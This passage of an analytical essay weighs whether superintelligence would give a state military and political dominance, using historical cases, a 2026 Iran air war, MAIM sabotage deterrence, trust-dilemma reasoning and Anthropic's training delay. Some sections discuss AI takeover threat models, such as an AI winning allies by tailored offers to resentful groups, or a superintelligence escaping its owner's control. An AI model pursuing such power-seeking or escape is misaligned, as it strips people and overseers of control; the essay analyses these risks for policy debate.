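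A superintelligence could change the result by protecting its owner. If it cut the expected damage to the United States from 1,000 to 50, the American limit would rise to 40 percent. The American limit would exceed Kim's only if the damage fell below 25, a reduction of more than 97.5 percent. Fearon's argument therefore depends on countermeasures that preserve North Korea's ability to retaliate. New ways of hurting North Koreans from a distance would not be enough, because Kim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

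The auction can also favour the stronger state. If a nuclear power cares little about a remote island, a rival with better conventional forces might take it safely. Leaders also have to guess each other's limits, and each has a reason to exaggerate their own, so two governments could both bid too high and end up in a war neither wanted. Fearon accepts that this risk grows the more both sides care, and mentions Taiwan as a place where it could arise.

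### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During that time, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman responded with an airlift, which supplied the city for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade. Truman also sent B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons.

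Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The American government never carried out such strikes.

Part of the reason was that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to fewer than two million in 1947. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning western Europe. American leaders may have held back because they lacked the will to start another war or because they doubted they could win it, and the outcome alone does not show which explanation is right.

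The American nuclear monopoly may still have deterred the Soviet Union. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, for example, although nobody can be sure what Stalin would have done if the United States had lacked the bomb. This fits the view that superior force is better at preventing an action than at reversing one. Scott Alexander's condition that America be willing to use its nuclear weapons was therefore hard to meet from 1945 to 1949.

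Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle ordinary international disputes today, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy a city over a fishing dispute is hard to believe. If an AI gave its owner more precise and less destructive weapons, the owner could make more believable threats, so Weisiger's doubt applies less to superintelligence than to the atomic bomb.

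### Afghanistan

The American advantage over the Taliban was enormous and lasted 20 years. The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), recalls that the Taliban held out through several weeks of bombing in autumn 2001. They fell when American aircraft switched to supporting local Afghan fighters, who advanced alongside small teams of US special forces. The aircraft made the advance possible, but the local fighters were the ones who could take and hold towns.

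Keeping a new government in power proved much harder. American troop numbers in Afghanistan peaked at about 100,000 in 2011, and the Taliban could seldom beat them in open battle. But Taliban fighters learned to survive air attacks, and many sheltered in the tribal areas of Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state that the United States was not going to invade. In 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, even though the Americans had left the Afghan government considerable air power. A month later General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, admitted to Congress that his country had suffered a strategic defeat.

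Better AI might have found more Taliban fighters and saved many lives. It is less clear that AI could have saved the Afghan government, which collapsed largely because its soldiers stopped fighting for it. Presidents of both parties also wanted to leave Afghanistan even though fewer than 30 American service members died there each year from 2015 to 2019.

### The 2026 air war on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air. According to Just Security, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and quickly gained almost complete control of the sky. The American military used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data to help choose targets.

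Arquilla reports an average of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks. If people had reviewed them one at a time around the clock, they would have had just under three minutes for each. The US Air Force hopes that AI will eventually let it hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each.

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Arquilla says it killed 150 people, including 120 children. The school stood next to a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Arquilla, the AI relied on data from before the school opened a decade ago. A person approved the strike, but nobody checked the latest satellite images. More capable AI might well have caught this mistake, so the strike is better evidence of the dangers of hurried targeting in 2026 than of the limits of superintelligence.

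The stated aims of the war with Iran changed as it went on. Just Security notes that official American statements focused on Iran's missiles, navy, nuclear programme and support for allied armed groups, while American and Israeli leaders also hinted at a change of government. After the attack, Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and reopening it became another aim.

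| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missile forces and navy | Extensive destruction, but Iran could still threaten shipping |
| End the nuclear programme | In August, nobody had verified where much of the enriched uranium was |
| Change the government | Air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba, who is considered at least as hardline, succeeded him |
| End support for allied armed groups | Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen began a new offensive in September |
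| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | In December, Iran reported that tankers were still hitting mines there |

In June the two governments announced a preliminary deal. Reuters' *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that the war had killed thousands of people and that the deal left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks. Fighting resumed in July. The 60-day deadline for a full settlement then passed without one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At the end of August, Hindustan Times' *Six months after first strikes, Iran hasn't lost* (2026) reported that sanctions had battered but not broken the Iranian government.

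The United States and Iran both say they are winning. Iran's deputy foreign minister declared in June that the enemy had failed in all its aims, according to Arab News' *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel* (2026). President Donald Trump wrote on 3 December that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" with a naval blockade and without using major force. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that American forces had by then turned away 163 commercial vessels. After nine months, Iran had not accepted the main American demands, though the blockade may yet bring concessions.

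Arquilla calls the air campaign a failure and compares it with the bombing of North Korea and North Vietnam, which also caused immense destruction without bringing victory. He expects AI-guided drones to transform fighting on the battlefield, but he objects to the hope that faster targeting will make bombing win wars by itself. A 2026 article from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, likewise faults Trump for believing that air power alone could achieve his aims.

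Just Security is more favourable. It calls the campaign tactically impressive and warns against crediting or blaming air power alone for a conflict that also involves a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy. It adds that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 were relatively effective because their aim was limited. But it also concludes that five months of control of the air had produced "extensive destruction but not compliance". The two assessments differ more about how well the air force performed than about whether Iran gave in.

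Just Security offers two explanations for Iran's endurance. Killing Khamenei on the first night used up the greatest threat the attackers had and showed Iran's remaining leaders that their own survival was at stake. Iran also did not need a strong navy to close the strait, because shipowners stayed away as long as an attack seemed likely enough.

The war was cheap for the United States by some measures. The Department of Defense estimated its cost at $48.3 billion by November, about 2 percent of what the United States spent in Afghanistan. Iran could not stop the bombers, but it could do political damage to the government that sent them. The closure of the strait raised fuel prices around the world, including for American voters, and the president's party lost control of Congress that month. Many people attributed the defeat partly to the war.

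### Cortés and his allies

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has a superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. In the popular version of that story, Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards used guns, steel and horses to bring down the empire between 1519 and 1521. If this version were true, better technology would have led almost directly to political control.

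Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of AI 2027, made a detailed case for the comparison in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was thinking mainly of an AI that seizes power for itself, but his reasoning also applies to people with AI advisers. Besides Cortés, he discusses Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo thinks that three such successes from one small region within a few decades cannot be a coincidence.

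Kokotajlo does not think the conquistadors' technology was overwhelming. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of conquest. He describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

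Historians also emphasise the Spaniards' native allies. Writing for Oxford University Press (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo rejects the story of the 500 Spaniards because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as warriors, guides and translators. Kokotajlo himself puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. According to a summary of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

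The Aztecs probably did not surrender out of awe. The historian Camilla Townsend notes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Francisco López de Gómara, one of the first writers to claim in print that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, had never been to the Americas.

The other main objection to the analogy is that smallpox and other European diseases killed vast numbers of people who had no immunity to them. SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's book lists epidemics first among the five factors he thinks explain the conquest, followed by divisions among native peoples. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. That is a fair reply about conquest in general, but Afonso mostly wanted to control ports and sea trade, which takes far fewer people than ruling an inland empire.

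Historians disagree on how much weight to give disease. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent books, describes authors who resist popular explanations based on technology or disease and pay closer attention to the choices both sides made.

These findings weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' version of the analogy more than Kokotajlo's. An overwhelming force would not have needed allies for 98 percent of its army. But if Cortés succeeded by finding people who hated the Aztecs and turning them into soldiers, an AI with exceptional political skill might do something similar with only modestly better weapons.

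Military superiority would need suitable conditions to bring political results. Cortés found many peoples who already resented Aztec rule and had little sense of belonging to one nation. Modern states are often more united against a foreign attacker, and even deep divisions may not be enough to bring down a government. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters shortly before the 2026 war, and it still survived the attack.

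Conquest also did not give Spain direct control, which took an extremely long time to establish. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages, so they ruled through native elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. This solved the problem of occupation but left much of the old order in place, which a state hoping to remake its rivals would probably not want.

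### Whether a large enough lead would make will unnecessary

AI strategists can reply that none of these stronger sides had a superintelligence. A large enough lead might make force so cheap that a state would need little will to use it. In the invented war above, the attacker gave up after five years because it was paying $20 billion a year for an aim worth $100 billion. If AI and robots cut the cost to $2 billion a year, the attacker could continue for 50 years and outlast a defender willing to fight for 30.

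The historical cases differ in how much they can tell us about this reply.

| Case | How costly was force for the stronger side? | Bearing on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | An invasion could bring nuclear retaliation | Little, unless AI first defeats the deterrent |
| Nuclear monopoly | War could have cost western Europe | Little, because the lead was too small to make war cheap |
| Afghanistan | Very costly overall, but with few American deaths in later years | Some, because lower losses did not keep the United States committed |
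| Iran | Cheap to bomb, but costly once Iran closed the strait | The most, because cheap force did not bring compliance |
| Aztecs | Cheap for Spain | Some, because allies did most of the fighting |

Iran comes closest to the strategists' scenario, since the United States could bomb almost at will while losing few of its own people. The case shows that an attack with few losses can still start an expensive war if the defender finds something valuable to threaten. A superintelligence might also remove that option by clearing every mine and finding every launcher near the strait. In *Modern Military Problems*, the economist Arnold Kling suggests a simpler version of this idea, in which AI mapping of Iran's commanders and weapons, together with miniature robots in place of special forces, could win a future war. But shipowners and insurers would also have to believe the danger was over, and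 a few hidden mines might be enough to keep them away.

Some aims need less cooperation than others. A state that wanted only to stop its rivals from building advanced AI could bomb their datacentres without having to govern anyone. The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had a similarly narrow aim. Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability, yet his government cited the nuclear programme among its reasons for attacking again within a year. Bombing may therefore be enough to delay a programme, but the attacker must be able to see what survives and be willing to return. Better surveillance would help the attacker see what survives, and cheaper force would make it more willing to return, so the strategists' reply is strong for such aims.

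For aims that require cooperation, AI might persuade people instead of forcing them. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to produce more suspicion and division. Weisiger agrees, arguing that no message would make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. He adds that people who suspect that a message is AI propaganda may resist an occupier more stubbornly.

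But an attacker may not need to persuade a majority. Cortés won over some of the Aztecs' enemies and subjects, and the divisions that Fearon predicts would make it easier to find such allies. AI could look for resentful minorities, ambitious generals and officials open to bribery, and make each a different offer. This seems a more plausible use of superhuman persuasion than converting a whole nation. Such offers could break up a government, but whoever took power afterwards would have their own aims, as America's Afghan allies did.

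The remaining possibility is to coerce people permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime" and increase a state's leverage abroad. Robots could also serve as the police that occupiers usually lack. A common rule of thumb, which the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual repeats, calls for at least 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iran's roughly 90 million people, that would mean 1.8 million, more than all the active-duty members of the American armed forces. The factories in AI 2027 produce a million robots a month, so they could supply that number in less than two months.

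The robots would have to do police work, including telling rebels from shopkeepers. Surveillance could make this much easier by recording where everyone goes and whom they meet. The inhabitants might still work slowly, hide goods or destroy equipment, but an occupier that used robots for most work would need less from them. None of the historical cases involved this combination, so the critics' claim that occupation requires consent is weakest here.

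History supports the argument that military superiority does not bring political results less than it seems to. The Soviet Union controlled much of eastern Europe for four decades against the wishes of many people there. It crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, and in 1968 it led an invasion of Czechoslovakia to end the communist government's liberal reforms. Its army was still strong when its control ended in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev decided not to use force again and the communist governments fell within months. Robots would remove the danger that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but a leader would still have to be willing to give the order.

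## Whether belief in AI dominance produces the race it describes

Critics also accuse AI strategists of determinism about the race itself. They argue that some strategists describe the race to superintelligence as unstoppable, and that governments that believe this will join it, which would help make the prediction come true.

Critics can point to Hendrycks and colleagues, who write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance, which feeds a bitter race, and that "Voluntary industry pauses or attempts to exclude government involvement cannot change this reality." An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other side's success more, so that "both players are compelled to race". It argues that each state ignores the risk of extinction because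 everyone shares that risk, while only the winner gets the prize.

That reasoning has a gap, because a risk of extinction is no smaller for a state that shares it with others. A better version is that joining the race adds little to the danger if the rival will race anyway. But each state's decision then depends on what it expects the other to do, and those expectations can change. The Lowy Institute article itself ends by calling for "a fundamental restructuring of the game", which would make no sense if nobody could affect the race.

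Hendrycks and colleagues give more specific reasons for dismissing a voluntary moratorium. Its supporters want countries to stop when tests show that an AI system has dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but armed forces want those same abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will break such treaties unless someone threatens force, but they think rivals could stop a project by threatening to sabotage it. Their argument is about governments' incentives, which other governments can change.

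### Whether a threat depends on how people describe it

Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when political actors turn an issue into a security threat by presenting it as one. According to this theory, no objective test determines which issues governments will treat this way. In 1994, for example, a United Nations report described hunger and disease as matters of "human security", although neither had suddenly become more dangerous.

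The theory suggests that governments have some choice about which parts of AI to treat as a threat. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in January 2025, American politicians could have worried mainly that anyone could download and modify it, but many worried instead that it was Chinese. The first concern leads towards common rules on releasing models, in which China also has an interest, while the second leads towards a race. If each government treats every advance by the other as a military threat, both will spend more on military AI, and each will take the other's spending as proof that it was right.

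Attitudes to a weapon can change. American leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953, but not against Iraq in 1991, when small ones might have been useful. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the difference to a taboo that developed between the two wars. Scholars dispute how strong the taboo is, and it did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

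Descriptions have more influence for superintelligence than for missiles, because governments can count missiles and measure their range, but nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence would do. The description has already become a matter for diplomacy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

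Belief that AI would bring military dominance is not the only cause of the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and blames the race on competition for market share and investors' money. Companies would still have these motives even if all military leaders doubted that AI could win wars. Karpf argues that regulation could change what the market rewards.

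The belief does, however, make people less willing to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react to the overwhelming American lead that Amodei wants.

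### How competition limits what states can choose

The best defence of the strategists comes from Allan Dafoe's 2015 work on technological determinism. He calls his explanation "military-economic adaptationism". When some states adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger, others either copy it or lose wars, trade and influence to them. Eventually, most of the states that still matter use the technology. Each government made a choice, but those that refused had less effect on what happened next, so the technology appears to have caused the result.

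Japan, for example, adopted industrial technology under military pressure, although the people who argued over it in the 1860s might have decided otherwise. In 1853, American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The Japanese argued for years about how to respond and fought a civil war before a new government set out to build modern industry and armed forces. Japan went on to defeat Russia in 1905.

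Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about technology in general in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when competition between states increases. In their account, competition affects adoption by influencing leaders, who still make the decisions.

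AI strategists can argue that if AI makes states much stronger, a government that declines it will fall behind, so most governments will choose to compete. This argument doesn't assume that technology has a will of its own.

But the same pressure gives a state that fears an enemy's AI as much reason to adopt decoys, printed codes and better-hidden submarines as to adopt AI. A strategist who expects competition to drive China to race therefore cannot assume that China would neglect these countermeasures after falling behind. Dafoe's mechanism predicts that threatened states will try to adapt, a response that critics accuse strategists of leaving out, but it does not guarantee that they will adapt in time. The Aztecs had strong reasons to adapt to the Spaniards and lost within about two years.

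Competing states are also freer to refuse a weapon when they would lose little by doing so. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and neither was conquered. But the United States still had nuclear weapons, and South Africa's leaders thought the threats to their country were fading. A government that believes a rival's AI could disarm it would find it much harder to refuse the technology.

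The technology also has to be useful to the state that adopts it. A superintelligence that escapes its owner's control would not make the owner stronger, so competition should eventually favour states that waited until they could control one. With most technologies, cautious states can learn from the failures of reckless ones, but they might not survive to do so if the first serious failure were a global catastrophe.

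### What leaders believe about a rival's AI

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues on how to prevent attacks on AI projects. He argues that peace between states depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do and expect it to do. His main concern is preventive attack, in which a state uses force to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Such an attack could be a missile strike on a datacentre, a cyberattack or the assassination of researchers.

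A false belief is enough to cause such an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 1,000 units if a rival disarmed it. Attacking the rival's datacentres would halve the chance of this but bring an expected loss of 150 units from retaliation. The attack looks worthwhile if the government puts the chance of being disarmed above 30 percent, since half of 30 percent of 1,000 is 150. If the true chance is 2 percent, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 10 units. But a government that believes the chance is 40 percent expects to prevent a loss of 200 units, so it attacks. Even if Fearon is right that AI will not make a disarming strike possible, a war could still start because a government thought it would.

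| Could the rival's AI make a disarming strike possible? | Does the threatened government think so? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No special reason to attack |
| No | Yes | It may attack, or spend heavily on defences it does not need |
| Yes | Yes | It may attack, but it also has reason to prepare countermeasures |
| Yes | No | It does too little to protect its weapons |

Mueller advises the leading country to avoid "overselling" AI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because AI companies are heard more widely and want to attract investment. But if the danger is real, playing it down could leave other countries, and the leading country's own public, unprepared.

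Mueller does not think a preventive war is likely. Leaders seldom take risks they know to be large, and wars between states are rare even though hostility is common. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack. Mueller's counterexample is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position would only get worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. He also suggests that they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and make better use of them. In that case, there might be less of a race than American strategists assume.

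Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments have to guess at each other's abilities, so a quick and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Faster progress would shorten the period of guessing but also give governments less time to discover a wrong guess. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, which governments may be least willing to offer when they think the winner will dominate.

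### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use states' fear of a rival's dominance to prevent any state from achieving it. They argue that no state will risk an all-out attempt at superintelligence if it expects rivals to wreck the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or software. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the datacentre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. Burying a datacentre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

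For this threat to restrain the leading state, several beliefs have to be in place.

- The rival must believe that the project endangers it, or it will have no reason to attack.
- The leading state must believe that the rival is willing to attack and able to succeed.
- Both must be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, or the rival might attack a datacentre that only runs chatbots.

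Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that much of this depends on perception. They warn that even rumours of a fortified datacentre could cause alarm, and they recommend inspections and a clear understanding of which actions would lead to which responses. They also suggest putting large datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Secret sabotage is a problem for this kind of deterrence because it can delay a project without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. This protects the saboteur from retaliation, but a state that blames a software bug will start again.

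Threatening to sabotage the rival's AI in return may not help the leading state either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly trade a rook for a queen, as in chess. If both countries lost their best AI projects, the trailing state would lose less. The leading state would need to threaten something the rival valued more than its AI, which could turn a dispute over datacentres into a larger war.

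MAIM also conflicts with Mueller's advice about overselling. If the leading country persuaded its rivals that AI would bring no great military advantage, they would have less reason to sabotage its AI projects, and the threat meant to restrain it would weaken. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, states following MAIM would risk war over a danger that mostly does not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues can partly answer this because they also want to stop projects that might lose control of their AI. A rival could reasonably fear that outcome even if it thought its nuclear weapons would remain safe.

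### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let the first state to build it overpower all others, and governments know this, a government that starts a race gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes. Chinese and Russian officials can read statements about this kind of dominance. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Amodei, who once wrote of "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

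By their account, a state can avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. The first is that its rivals don't know how important superintelligence is, but people who argue for racing assume they do. The second is that its project stays secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. The third is that its rivals think they can win the race themselves, but then the race must be close, and the state cannot count on winning.

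A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of its superintelligence. If it did, the people in charge of the system would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe war, loss of control and concentration of power as three barriers a state must get past to "win".

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one state.

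| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

The payoff of 3 for racing alone comes from the barriers. Suppose winning safely is worth 10 and failing is worth nothing, and the state has a 75 percent chance of avoiding war, an 80 percent chance of keeping control and a 50 percent chance of preserving its democracy. Its chance of doing all three is 30 percent, so racing alone is worth 3 on average, less than the 4 it gets if both states hold back.

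With these values, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Two governments with identical interests could therefore race or cooperate depending on what they expect of each other. A strategist who persuades both that the race is inevitable makes each think the other is less likely to hold back, which can cause the race without any change in the technology.

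The result depends on the figures. If the chance of getting past each barrier were 80 percent, racing alone would be worth about 5.1, and the state would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. Advocates of racing can consistently reject the trust dilemma if they are optimistic about control and think rivals are unlikely to attack. They can also point out that holding back alone is the worst outcome in the table. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports an agreement that both sides can check, but gives little support for stopping without one.

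Researchers also disagree about whether such checks are possible. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so closely connected that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn each side's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

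The present industry looks more like Vaynman and Volpe's description. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and largely the same research supports both efforts. A government project devoted to superintelligence would be easier to recognise, but a country could get there without one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine a project and report only whether it complied, which would protect its secrets if both sides trusted the inspectors.

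### Anthropic's delay

Events in late 2026 give some evidence of how much choice the participants have. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democracies and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

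On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies.

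Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. During a waiting period, researchers can keep using the previous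 model, which is only slightly worse.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

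The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe those periods throughout takeoff. All the figures come from one group's modelling, so they cannot be used to confirm one another, and Lifland describes those for the longer wait as highly uncertain. If the figures are roughly right, these measures would provide much less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

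The delay shows that a leading company can slow part of its work without waiting for a law or a treaty. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors might have preferred speed. But if the delay sets the company back only a few days, it is weak evidence that anyone would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead. A company that is behind might also be less willing to wait.

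Amodei rejects determinism about the dangers of AI. He criticises people who imagine that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and societies. Yet he treats the race with authoritarian states as a fact that rules out a pause. Lifland disagrees and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

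### The talks with China and the Paris Call

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but they have not agreed to slow down. *'Under human control'* (Business Times, 2026) reported that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House in September while President Trump resisted curbs. CBS News reported that they still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

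After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the two countries were still competing for supremacy in AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

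A safety channel could still reduce the danger that Mueller describes. If a Chinese datacentre failed, officials could ask whether the cause was an accident before blaming the United States, and an American company could report an escaped AI agent before China mistook it for an attack. Mueller recommends this kind of dialogue, though he claims only that it would help "in at least a small way". The agreement on military decisions might also slow both armed forces, since it would keep people in jobs that AI could do faster, but neither government can easily check whether the other complies.

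France organised a broader effort. Signers of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) recognise a "common responsibility" to build safe AI. The text, as reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The United States and China did not sign.

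These efforts are evidence against the claim that the competitors have no choice, since governments and companies that believed they had none would have little reason to negotiate. They are much weaker evidence that the competitors will choose restraint. In the invented trust dilemma, each government holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, and promises that neither can check will do little to raise that estimate.
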